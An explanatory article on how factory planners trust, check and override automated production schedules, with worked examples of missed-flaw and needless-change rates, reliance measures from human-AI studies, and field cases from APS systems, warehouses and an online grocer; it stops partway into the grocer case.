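# Trust and over-reliance on automated schedules in industrial planning

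## What does a human planner do when software builds the schedule?

Production scheduling means deciding which job runs on which machine, in what order, and when each job starts. For most of the twentieth century people did this by hand, on wall charts and later in spreadsheets. In many plants software now builds the schedule, and a planner, called a "scheduler" in much of the research, accepts, edits or rejects it. The planner can make a mistake by accepting a schedule that cannot work or by replacing a schedule with a worse one.

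There is far more research on planning software than on the people who use it. For *Marrying math and mind* (2025), Azani, Tan and colleagues searched the literature since 2000 and found 34,397 articles on designing production planning systems. Only 856 discussed the role of humans. After screening those and following citations, they had 24 papers that dealt directly with how planners and systems interact.

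### From forecast to machine sequence

Short-term planning, as Azani and colleagues describe it, starts with a forecast of demand based on past sales. In a plant that makes pumps, the forecast feeds a master production schedule, which states what the plant will make and when, such as a hundred pumps of one model in the second week of March. Material requirements planning (MRP) then works out which castings, seals and bolts the plant needs. Once the materials arrive, job-shop scheduling sets the order of work on the machines. Companies redo these plans weekly or daily and look less than six months ahead. Managers typically make longer-term decisions, such as whether to buy another lathe, once a year and look more than two years ahead.

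Each planning step limits the next. The planner at the last step receives a list of jobs that somebody else chose, and if the list holds more work than the plant can do, no sequence will make it feasible. MacCarthy (2006), in *Organizational, Systems and Human Issues in Production Planning, Scheduling and Control*, makes this point against classical scheduling theory, which takes a fixed set of jobs as given. A better sequence may reduce the number of late jobs in an overloaded plant, but it does not fix the underlying shortage of capacity.

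Sequencing is still too hard to work out by hand. On one machine, n jobs can run in n! orders (n × (n−1) × ... × 1), which is six for three jobs, 3,628,800 for ten, and about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty. A computer that checks a billion orders a second would need 77 years to check all the orders for twenty jobs. Ten jobs that each visit five machines give up to (10!)^5 combinations, roughly 6 × 10^32, although many of those could never run. No known method avoids this growth in the worst case, but good solvers discard whole families of sequences without listing them. Boasson (2007) therefore goes a bit too far in claiming, in *Human Aspects of Scheduling*, an MIT thesis built around one factory, that the only way to truly solve a hard problem of this kind is to list every solution and pick the best.

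The traditional solution is a simple rule. Boasson lists the standard ones: shortest job first, earliest due date first, and first come first served. Each ranks jobs by a single feature and ignores everything else, so a person can apply it by hand but will often miss a better schedule.

### What goes in, and what the planner sees

A scheduling system is software that builds or proposes a schedule, using anything from a simple rule to a much more elaborate method. The solver is the part that searches for the best schedule under stated constraints and goals. Factories often buy a scheduling system in the form of an advanced planning and scheduling (APS) system, which plans production within limits on machines, materials and labour. An APS system usually gets its data from an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the company-wide record of orders, stock and purchases.

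McKay and Wiers (2006), in *The Human Factor in Planning and Scheduling*, list the usual inputs to a schedule: each job's route through the plant, the required order of tasks, what each machine can do and when it is available, set-ups, processing times, earliest start dates and due dates, and sometimes lateness penalties and expected yield. A schedule counts as feasible if it meets four conditions according to the system's records: machines are assigned only work they can do, and only one task at a time where that is their limit; machines run only when they are available; tasks keep their required order; and no job starts before it is ready to be worked on.

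The solver looks for the feasible schedule that scores best on some goal. Common goals are the fewest late jobs and the shortest makespan, which is the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last. Van der Krogt, Little and Simonis (2009), who built scheduling systems for several manufacturers, report in *Scheduling in the Real World* that companies mostly don't know their goal, though textbooks assume they do. These manufacturers could not say how much a shorter makespan was worth against, for instance, one more team on shift. Showing them a few small schedules and asking which they liked did work. The goal can also change over time. A maker of mobile network equipment preferred to give each team a single product group for the first few months after a reorganisation, and then to switch to a schedule with fewer teams, each handling two groups.

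The planner typically sees the result as a Gantt chart, with a row for each machine, time running from left to right, and a bar for each job. The screen also shows lateness figures and alerts for jobs that will miss their due dates. In better tools, the planner can drag a bar elsewhere, or freeze part of the schedule and let the solver redo the rest. Changing a proposed schedule in any way, or rejecting it, is an override.

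### Three jobs on one machine

Suppose one machine has three jobs to run from hour 0, and jobs can't be interrupted once they start. Job A takes 2 hours and is due at hour 9. Job B takes 3 hours and is due at hour 5. Job C takes 4 hours and is due at hour 9. The system proposes the order B, A, C. According to its records, B ends at hour 3, A at hour 5 and C at hour 9, so the chart shows three bars with no gaps, late jobs or alerts.

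But the material for B reaches the plant only at hour 2, and nobody has entered this in the system. If the shop follows the proposal, the machine stands idle for two hours, B ends at hour 5, A at hour 7 and C at hour 11, two hours late. A planner who has heard about the delivery runs A first, so A ends at hour 2, B at hour 5 and C at hour 9, all on time. The late material is a missing constraint, a real limit that is not in the scheduling system.

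With three jobs it is possible to check every order:

| Order | Late jobs on the system's records | Late jobs when B's material arrives at hour 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | none | none |
| A, C, B | B by 4 hours | B by 4 hours |
| B, A, C | none | C by 2 hours |
| B, C, A | none | A by 2 hours |
| C, A, B | B by 4 hours | B by 4 hours |
| C, B, A | B by 2 hours | B by 2 hours |

The solver calculated correctly. According to its records, three job sequences would finish with no late jobs, and it returned one of them. Only the sequence A, B, C still has no late jobs when the material arrives late. The shortest-job-first rule would also have produced A, B, C, but by luck, so a good outcome does not prove that anyone knew the material would be late.

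The planner's correction also looks worse on the screen. B finishes two hours before it is due in the proposed schedule, but exactly when it is due in the planner's. A manager who judged the override only from the system's records would conclude that the planner gave up two hours of safety margin for no benefit.

If the delivery slips to hour 3, no order finishes every job on time. The planner can run C, B, A and deliver B two hours late, or run A, B, C and deliver B and C an hour late each. Which is better depends on the customers, and the planner may do best to call them and ask who can wait.

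### Why the missing constraint stays missing

The obvious remedy is to enter the delivery time as an earliest start date, which is a standard input. The difficulty is getting someone to enter it before the solver runs. Azani and colleagues cite late suppliers as an example of a change that systems fail to pick up in time. At the network equipment plant, van der Krogt and colleagues found that workers often forgot to scan the piece they were working on, so the records showed a free station and a product waiting in a buffer. Human planners tend to recognise such errors and allow for them, while a solver computes with the wrong data. Customers also forgot to mention some constraints, and noticed only when an early prototype produced a schedule that broke one.

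Planners know some things that are hard to record in scheduling software. In a case study from 1992, McKay looked at the information planners used to turn a computed sequence into one the shop could run. Much of it could in principle have gone into a program, but about 30% could not easily or legally be included. One decision depended on a crew's attitude during training, which mattered for one job on one shift of one day. Another planner kept a worker with an alcohol problem away from critical jobs. The 30% figure comes from a single study more than thirty years old, and better shop-floor data has probably reduced it since, although the worker's drinking would be as awkward to put in a database today as it was then.

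MacCarthy doubts that any factory could specify all its constraints at the outset, as a theorist might say it should. The factory would have to predict the availability of every person, tool and material at the level of detail and timing the model requires, even though these change by the hour.

But planners are not always right when they disagree with the software. Some human schedules look better because they break rules. Van der Krogt and colleagues describe a system for scheduling poultry transport from farms to processors, where the human schedulers had often overloaded trucks to make the plan more efficient, risking heavy fines for animal welfare and road safety violations. In some plants, planners also have little to add. McKay and Wiers accept that process industries, automated work cells and automated assembly lines can often run a computed sequence unchanged, because conditions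 stay stable for long enough. Wiers and van der Schaaf (1997), in *A framework for decision support in production scheduling tasks*, likewise divide the work between planner and system according to the type of production unit.

### The rest of the planner's job

Researchers who observed planners in factories found that they spent little of their time generating schedules. Crawford, MacCarthy and colleagues (1999), in *Investigating the Work of Industrial Schedulers through Field Study*, complained that little was known about real scheduling practice, and developed methods for observing it. The fieldwork that followed led Jackson, Wilson and MacCarthy to a model of the job in 2004, which MacCarthy summarises. In most cases an information system or job-release system had already generated the schedule, and the planners worked to get it carried out. Besides their formal duties, they had maintenance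 tasks, such as checking data from different sources against each other, and compensation tasks, which make up for failures elsewhere, such as a forgotten order for parts.

For *Scheduling the scheduling task* (Larco, Fransoo and Wiers, 2017), four researchers sat beside eight planners at a large chemical company for a total of nineteen eight-hour shifts and logged every task. On average, the planners spent 50.5% of their time obtaining information and passing it on, 27.1% on decisions about the schedule, and 10.6% on monitoring stocks and production. They completed fewer than one new scheduling task a day, but nearly eight reschedulings. The share of time spent on decisions ranged from 6% to 54% across shifts. The planners all worked for one company, in a central office away from the plants, so the results might differ in a factory where the planner sits next to the machines. However, the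 ordering of activities by time spent agrees with what Jackson and colleagues saw elsewhere.

One planner, for example, starts to analyse possible production sequences at 9:35 in the morning and breaks off after seven minutes to ask the plant about capacity and stocks. At 9:51 the planner asks a sales representative to delay some orders to free capacity. The planner then deals with a problem with a delivery note, a question from sales about an item that had run out, and then e-mail, before turning to the plan for filling drums at 10:06. Across all the shifts, interruptions cut short about a quarter of the tasks, and the planners caused most of those interruptions themselves.

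Negotiation matters because it changes the problem the solver was given. McKay spent six months in a factory that assembled printed circuit boards and found a planner who did not treat capacity, demand or even the machines' technical characteristics as fixed, and who used more than a hundred rules of thumb to head off trouble. This planner also kept several schedules at once: a political one for everyone to see, a realistic one, an idealistic one, and an optimistic one passed on to the line by word of mouth. McKay and Wiers say they have seen planners keep multiple schedules in every factory they have worked with. A researcher who compares "the planner's schedule" with the software's should therefore check which of the planner's schedules it is.

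The planner still has to make sure the shop follows the schedule. Boasson describes planners as enforcing schedules as much as writing them, and they also repair the plan when a machine breaks down. In a 1996 study of four planners at a truck manufacturer, Wiers found that a good schedule doesn't guarantee that production will go well. The planners ran comparable production units in quite different ways, and some of their interventions helped at first but did harm later.

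### Trust and reliance

All of this leaves the planner limited time to check the software's proposals, so the planner has to decide how closely to check each schedule. The terms for discussing that decision come from research on automation in general, including autopilots, ship navigation and process control.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, which for a planner means how far they act on the schedule as proposed, and it is all that an acceptance log records. Trust and reliance often move together, but time pressure, workload and self-confidence can make them differ. A planner who distrusts the system may still release its schedule because the night shift is about to start and needs something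 to run. Another may trust the system and still rework its schedule after a call from the sales director.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named three ways people use automation badly. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or under-use. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who must work with the result. A company that makes planners sign off schedules they have no time to read would be an example of abuse.

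Over-reliance on a schedule means accepting a flawed one when a worthwhile check would have caught the flaw. If a glance at the delivery list would have shown that B's material was late, accepting B, A, C was over-reliance. If the supplier's truck broke down an hour after the planner released the schedule, the delay was bad luck, even though job C is just as late. Under-reliance means changing or rejecting a schedule that was better than its replacement. Suppose B's material was in stock all along, and the planner moved C to the front because its customer had complained loudly. The order C, B, A makes B two hours late, whereas no job would have been late under the proposed schedule. In a real factory, a count of overrides is not enough to tell these cases apart.

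Trust calibration is the match between a planner's trust and the system's quality. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. The match has to hold for individual schedules, not only on average. If a system's schedules are sound nine times in ten, and a planner accepts nine in ten but picks the rejects at random, the two rates agree. Yet 9% of all schedules are flawed ones that the planner accepts, and another 9% are sound ones that the planner rejects.

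Lee and See describe two further properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with a system's capability. Specificity is whether the person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. A planner whose trust is highly specific might rely on the software for machine capacity but double-check its material dates, and might check those more carefully in the afternoon if the stock records update only overnight.

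Complacency means checking an automated system's output less than its error rate warrants. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that it arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Larco and colleagues recorded a working day of e-mails, stock queries and half-finished tasks, which closely fits these conditions, though they did not measure complacency.

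## How can anyone tell whether a planner trusts a schedule too much?

The easiest measure for a plant to collect is the share of proposed schedules that its planners accept. On its own, this rate is weak evidence of too much trust, because it depends on the software as much as on the planners. Accepting every schedule is right if they are all sound and badly wrong if a fifth of them are flawed, but the acceptance rate is 100% either way.

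Research on AI advice has the same problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the advice, and eight reported how often people switched to it after first deciding alone. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct.

### Two error rates

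An evaluator needs two rates, one for each kind of mistake a planner can make. The missed-flaw rate is the share of flawed schedules that the planner accepts. The needless-change rate is the share of sound schedules that the planner changes.

Suppose a system proposes 100 schedules, of which 20 are flawed. Planner X accepts them all. Planner Y changes 10 of the flawed schedules and 30 of the sound ones. Each needless change costs 500 euros, for example in extra set-ups.

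| | Planner X | Planner Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed-flaw rate | 20 of 20 (100%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Needless-change rate | 0 of 80 (0%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Total cost if an accepted flaw costs 5,000 euros | 100,000 euros | 65,000 euros |
| Total cost if an accepted flaw costs 1,000 euros | 20,000 euros | 25,000 euros |

X makes more correct decisions, but Y is much cheaper when missed flaws are expensive. Y makes three needless changes for every flaw it catches. Those three changes cost 1,500 euros in total, so Y is cheaper whenever a missed flaw costs more than that. Accuracy, the measure reported in 16 of the 22 experiments, doesn't include these costs and would always rank X higher.

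The example assumes that Y's changes repair the flaws. If only three of the ten did, Y would cost 100,000 euros at the higher price, the same as X. The example also leaves out the cost of Y's time. If Y checks all 100 schedules, the saving of 35,000 euros pays for up to 350 euros of checking per schedule.

An overall score can also rise while people get no better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

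Planner Z also changes 40 schedules, but those 40 include all 20 flawed ones. Y and Z both accept 60% of the schedules. At 5,000 euros per missed flaw, Z's decisions cost 10,000 euros and Y's cost 65,000.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits such losses into two parts. It compares a person first with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and then with one who must also accept the same share of recommendations as the person does. This separates reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few recommendations, from discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong ones. If an ideal planner could spot every flaw, all of X's 100,000 euros would be reliance loss, while Y's loss would be 10,000 euros of reliance loss and 55,000 of discrimination loss. X needs to start rejecting some schedules, and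 Y needs better information about which ones to reject.

Y also shows why Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition, which counts every accepted error as over-reliance. Y accepts 60 schedules where an ideal planner would accept 80, so overall Y relies on the system too little. Yet most of Y's losses come from accepting flawed schedules. The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice. Participants relied on the AI too often, which hurt their performance a little, but following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more.

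### When a check is worth making

Checking takes time, and a planner who checks everything may release the schedule too late to be useful. A simple rule is to check when

(chance of a flaw) × (chance that the check finds it) × (cost of the flaw) > cost of the check.

If 20% of schedules are flawed, a check finds half of the flaws, and a flaw costs 5,000 euros, then a check is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 500 euros. If only 2% are flawed, it is worth 50 euros. A check that costs 100 euros of the planner's time breaks even at a flaw rate of 4%, so it is worth doing in a plant where 20% of schedules are flawed but not in one where 2% are.

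False alarms lower these values. Suppose the check also leads the planner to change one in ten sound schedules, and each of these changes costs 500 euros. The check is then still worth 460 euros at a 20% flaw rate, but only 1 euro at 2%.

So a planner can reasonably accept some schedules unchecked, and is complacent only if the rule called for a check. The rule also changes how to interpret the missed-flaw rate. If the best available check finds half of the flaws, a planner who checks every schedule will still accept about ten of the twenty flawed ones. Planner Y's 50% may therefore involve no over-reliance, and only about half of Planner X's misses would count as over-reliance.

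The chance of a flaw varies from one schedule to the next. A planner who has just heard that a supplier is in trouble should check schedules that use that supplier's parts, even if the system is right 98% of the time. The rule also doesn't account for what planners learn from checking. Planners who never check may not notice that the flaw rate has risen, so a few random checks can be worth making even when each one costs more than it saves.

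*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies similar reasoning to complacency. It calculates the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Judged by this model, people in an earlier experiment who had consistently reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit complacency as the explanation. Unlike in the rule above, the best strategy in that simulation did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so the benchmark has to be worked out for each task.

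### What trust ratings leave out

Asking planners how much they trust the system is easy, and their answers are somewhat related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated their reliance on an AI system higher were more likely to follow its recommendations (a correlation of 0.425). But the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, so a manager who used a questionnaire to identify the planners who follow the system most would often choose the wrong people.

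Attitudes can also improve while behaviour stays the same. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information brought their confidence closer to the system's real reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice.

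A high trust rating may partly reflect how pleasant the software is to use. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski had 31 people, most with little scheduling experience, arrange 24 activities on a mock astronaut timeline. They used Playbook, a NASA tool that highlights activities that break a constraint. Trust averaged 5.94 on a 7-point scale. It correlated strongly with how attractive (0.69) and efficient (0.64) people found the tool, but not significantly with workload or scheduling experience. Playbook worked reliably throughout, so the high ratings may well have been deserved, and the experiment could not show whether they would have fallen if the tool had missed a violation. Participants also built or rearranged the schedules themselves, whereas a factory planner often judges a finished proposal. Still, if a plant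 redesigns the screen and then surveys its planners, some of the change in trust probably comes from the redesign.

### Comparing the planner's first answer with the final one

If a planner accepts a flawed schedule, it matters whether the software talked them out of a better one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide alone first, then show them the advice and let them revise their answer. They compute two rates:

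- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Perfect reliance would score 100% on both. The measure excludes cases where the first answer matched the advice. Someone who ends up agreeing in such a case may have relied on the AI or on their own judgement, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out.

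Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Among people who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. They usually kept their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. They judged 53.94% of the reviews correctly with the advice, compared with 55.50% without it.

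The experiment also included a four-question trust survey. People with higher trust scored higher on relative AI reliance, meaning they were better at accepting good advice, but lower on relative self-reliance, meaning they were worse at rejecting bad advice. Both effects were small but statistically clear. A trust score therefore can't show whether someone's reliance is appropriate.

This measure and the missed-flaw rate can give different results. In the example of the machine with three jobs, the material for job B arrives two hours late. A planner who hasn't heard about the delay might write the order B, A, C by hand, see the software propose the same order, and accept it. The missed-flaw rate includes this error, but Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. It should be counted when measuring the plant's costs, since job C is late either way. But it isn't evidence of too much trust, because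 the planner would have made the same mistake without the software.

The method is awkward to use in a factory because a planner would have to write a schedule before seeing each proposal, which would use up most of the time the software saves. Researchers could instead ask planners a smaller question before showing them the proposal, such as which job should run next or which order is most at risk. Schemmer and colleagues also suggest using a model to predict what people would have decided alone, based on cases they solved without advice. A plant might build such a model from schedules its planners wrote before it bought the software, if its products and machines have not changed too much.

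Schemmer and colleagues note that deciding before seeing the AI's advice may itself reduce over-reliance. They add that people may cling to their first answer, which could explain the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. Their measure so far covers only classification tasks. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, so the percentages are a poor guide to experienced planners.

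### Why schedules are harder to score

The quality of a schedule is a matter of degree, whereas a hotel review is either genuine or fake. A flawed schedule might make one job ten minutes late or stop a production line. Both error rates therefore depend on where the researcher draws the line between flawed and sound. Guo and colleagues avoid drawing one by scoring decisions by their payoff, so choosing the worse of two nearly equal options barely lowers the score. This works only if someone can put a price on the outcomes, which many manufacturers struggle to do.

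Planners also rarely accept or reject a schedule whole. If a planner moves three of sixty jobs, a strict count records an override, while a job-by-job count records 95% acceptance. Neither count shows whether the three moves mattered. When job B's material is late, a planner who changes the order from B, A, C to B, C, A has overridden the schedule without fixing its flaw, because B still runs first and job A is now two hours late instead of job C.

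Researchers studying AI-written text also find it hard to tell when people rely on it too much. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote customer-support answers with a language model. They could keep the model's text, edit it, delete parts, or add it to their own. Some wrote a correct answer, then added the model's text even though it contradicted theirs. Similarly, a planner can fix one part of a schedule but keep another part that no longer fits.

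The biggest difficulty is that the plant runs only one schedule. A flaw that the planner misses often leads to a late job or an idle machine, but when the planner replaces a sound schedule, nobody sees how well it would have done. Needless changes are therefore easier to overlook than missed flaws, and managers who learn only from visible failures will tend to push planners to override more often.

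Even the schedule that the planner releases changes on the shop floor when a machine breaks down, a worker calls in sick, or a supervisor swaps two jobs. A late order may therefore result from the automated proposal, the planner's edits, or something that happened afterwards.

### Four ways to measure reliance

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust questionnaire | The planner's attitude to the system | What the planner does, and whether the system deserves the rating |
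| Edit log | Changes the planner makes in the software | Whether the changes helped, and changes made outside the software |
| Seeded errors | Whether the planner catches flaws that researchers planted | Kinds of flaw nobody planted, and behaviour outside the test |
| Simulated replay | How the proposed and edited schedules would each have turned out | Constraints and workarounds that are not in the simulation |

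Edit logs cover real work and are easy to collect. But an acceptance looks the same in the log whether the planner spent an hour checking the schedule or accepted it without reading it. The log can also be wrong about what the shop did. If a planner keeps an official schedule and a separate real one, as McKay observed, a log of the official one can show reliance that never happened.

Seeding schedules with errors lets researchers know which ones are flawed and gives them enough flawed schedules to estimate how often a planner misses one. If 2% of a system's schedules are naturally flawed and a planner handles one schedule each working day, the planner would take about four years to encounter 20 flawed ones. Even then, a missed-flaw rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%. Researchers can plant 20 flaws in a few days, but planners who suspect a test may check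 more carefully than usual, and a higher flaw rate makes checking more worthwhile. Planting errors in a live factory would be reckless unless someone removed them before production started.

Simulated replay supplies the missing comparison between the proposed schedule and the planner's version. The researcher runs both through a computer model of the plant, with the same deliveries and breakdowns. The result depends heavily on what the model contains. If it lacks the true delivery time for a job, a planner's correction based on that time will look like a needless change.

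Replaying only the actual day can also make luck look like good judgment, as when a planner moves a job for no good reason and its original machine then breaks down. A fairer test is to run both the original and changed schedules through many plausible days, based on what the planner could have known when releasing the schedule. This requires a record of what the planner knew, including information from phone calls and conversations that rarely reaches a database.

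## Do factory planners follow automated schedules or overrule them?

Researchers studying factories have mostly found that planners often overrule the software. They have rarely estimated how the rejected schedules would have performed, so it is hard to tell whether the planners were right. There is better data on this from warehouses and retailers. There is also little field evidence on planners accepting flawed schedules, which researchers have studied mostly in laboratories.

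Of the 59,404 articles on production planning that Azani and colleagues found, only about one in seventy discusses the role of humans. Of the 24 papers they reviewed closely, nine are conceptual, eight are empirical studies, five are laboratory experiments, one is a field experiment, and one combines laboratory and empirical work. Only seven of the 24 focus on job-shop scheduling, and just two of those are empirical studies, both about putting planners' expertise into the algorithm. Silva (2009) let planners adjust informal constraints but not hard ones, and Merten, Hütt and Uygun (2022) developed a way to identify which parameters planners prioritize. Much of the factory evidence on overrides therefore comes from material requirements planning, where a planner typically changes the date or size of an order rather than the sequence of jobs on a machine.

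### Schedules that fall behind the shop floor

A Swedish manufacturer of large, heavy components for the energy industry tried to schedule its shop floor with an advanced planning and scheduling (APS) system. Researchers interviewed 18 of its employees between October 2020 and June 2021. Much of the work, such as welding, was manual. Many product variants shared the same resources but took different routes through the plant, and rework often went back to the shop floor. About a thousand orders were in progress, and one employee called it inhuman to expect four planners to keep track of 250 each.

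The APS system updated once a day, and a lot could change on the shop floor between updates. Staff kept moving orders ahead of their place in the plan because of pressing deadlines or their own experience. Eventually the company removed the software and went back to tracking work by hand on boards. One employee found the boards easier and clearer, and said they gave a sense of safety.

The employees disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some thought the software could have worked if everyone had followed it, and one considered it very good apart from the lack of live updates. Another said that a company isn't always ready to accept a system that shows how bad things are. The interviews aren't enough to determine who was right, because they include no count of the overrides and no estimate of what the original plans would have delivered. Outdated data and overrides may well have made each other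 worse. If a supervisor moves an urgent order forward, the planned start times of the orders behind it are wrong until the next update, which gives the next supervisor a good reason to ignore the plan too.

Lin, Hwang and Wang (2007), in *A reappraisal on advanced planning and scheduling systems*, reached a similar view of another APS installation, using interviews, system documents and participant observation. They concluded that incomplete, inconsistent and late data make automatic planning unrealistic in a complex, changing factory. They also blamed human and organisational factors, which technology-led projects tend to overlook.

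### Overruling an adequate model

Bad data does not fully explain why planners disregard a system's proposals. In *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, Fransoo and Wiers (2008) compared planners' decisions with the proposals of a system whose model represented reality adequately. They found that the planners still disregarded the proposals systematically and to a large extent, and did so more when the planning problem was more complex.

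That last result is hard to interpret. A computer's advantage over a person should be greatest on complex problems, so ignoring it should do the most harm there. But even an adequate model is more likely to leave something out when a problem has many parts. The comparison shows how far the planners departed from the proposals, but not how many of those departures were under-reliance.

Azani and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that planners make large adjustments mainly because planning systems lack necessary information. This is hard to reconcile with a site where the model was adequate, though the planners may have lacked information too. According to Azani and colleagues, Fransoo and Wiers proposed that planners could change the system's parameters instead of its final output, provided they got the feedback needed to set those parameters. For example, a planner who finds that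 castings always arrive three days late could correct the supplier's lead time once, instead of moving every order for castings by hand.

Overconfidence is another possible cause. Azani and colleagues credit Zoryk-Schalla, Fransoo and de Kok with the explanation that overconfidence affects planners' decisions when their intuition conflicts with the system's solution. But *Modeling the planning process in advanced planning systems* (2004), the three researchers' case study of how a company captured its planning process in software, also describes a problem with the software. Most companies plan in levels, each of which sets limits for the one below, and the researchers concluded that this hierarchy is very hard to capture in an advanced planning system. Users and organisations got around the problem by creating their own workflows. A planner in such a company could look overconfident in an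 edit log while following a routine that the whole department had agreed on.

The two causes call for different remedies. Feedback may help with overconfidence. In a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), telling managers how well they had performed raised the share who delegated to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. This result is reported in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*. Such feedback would do little for planners whose software doesn't match the way their company plans.

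### Sensible changes that add up badly

Overriding a schedule to help one order can still harm the plant as a whole. Moscoso, Fransoo and Fischer studied the Swiss defence supplier Oerlikon Contraves, which was trying to overhaul its planning system. According to *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance*, IESE Insight's summary of their work, the company had a common problem at the outset. Its planners rescheduled open orders and updated lead times, yet too many orders still arrived late.

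A planner who raises planned lead times to prevent late orders can make orders take longer without making them late less often. The average time an order spends in a plant equals the number of orders in progress divided by the number the plant finishes per day. Suppose a plant has 50 orders in progress and finishes 10 a day, so an order takes five days on average. Some orders are late, so a planner raises the planned lead time from five days to seven. The system now releases each order two days earlier, which puts another 20 orders on the floor. The plant still finishes only 10 a day, so the average order now takes 70 / 10 = 7 days. Orders are late about as often as before, and the new average seems to confirm that five days was too short, so the planner may raise the lead time again, to nine days.

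Azani and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which Haeussler and colleagues (2021) examined a trap of this kind. Suppliers update their lead times often to protect themselves from penalties, which causes overproduction, excess stock and still more human intervention. A planner caught in this loop could defend every change, so reviewing overrides one at a time would probably miss the problem.

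### Override rates in warehouses

Overrides are easier to count in warehouses, where workers make many similar decisions. Packers at the Alibaba Group follow instructions generated by an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that packers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that the deviations increased packing time. In some cases, packers deviated because they had more information than the algorithm, and therefore a better solution. For instance, an algorithm that focuses on using the volume of the box might choose one that is large enough but very awkward to fill.

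The researchers then changed the algorithm to allow for the packers' behaviour, and randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021) reports that, on the packages the new version targeted, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the old version, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The new version therefore prevented about a fifth of the switches on these packages. Even with the new version, packers overruled the algorithm far more often on these packages than the overall rate of 5.8% would suggest.

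A factory could use its own edit log in the same way. If planners keep moving the same kind of job off the same machine, the solver may lack a constraint that someone could add. The percentages don't apply to factory planning, because a packer sees at once whether the items fit in the box, while a planner often decides hours or days before anyone can see the result.

Staffing is closer to a planner's job, because the schedule affects many people and moving a worker to one area leaves another short. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (July 2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a Business Insider report based on internal Amazon documents and messages. According to the article, Amazon was testing software that recommends where warehouse staff should work, and some managers kept ignoring the recommendations or asking engineers to switch the automation off. Amazon hoped the software would save hundreds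 of millions of dollars a year. The article gives no override rate.

Some managers overrode the software because they thought that a warehouse changes too quickly for an algorithm to keep up, or that the work needed more people than the software recommended. Others wanted to protect the productivity of their own area, which gave them a reason to keep spare workers there even when moving them would help the warehouse as a whole. Better data won't end overrides of this kind, because the manager and the company have different goals. The same conflict can occur in factories, for example when a supervisor prefers long runs of one product because they make the supervisor's own machines look efficient.

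According to one of the Amazon documents, nobody can really measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers have to follow it, and another listed enforcement as the ultimate goal for 2026. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* likewise describes constant overrides as an obstacle to improving the system. But Amazon could test the algorithm by enforcing its recommendations on randomly selected shifts and comparing these with the rest. Enforcing them everywhere would leave no shifts for comparison and would also block managers' useful corrections. Amazon's spokesperson told Business Insider that the report's premise was incorrect. The spokesperson said that the company was running a pilot at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

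### Does overruling pay?

Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, tested whether overrides helped at a distribution centre of a large European online grocer, using data from 2020, when COVID-19 lockdowns disrupted demand, and from the year before. The grocer's system recommends how much of each product to order:

order = forecast demand until delivery + safety stock − current inventory position

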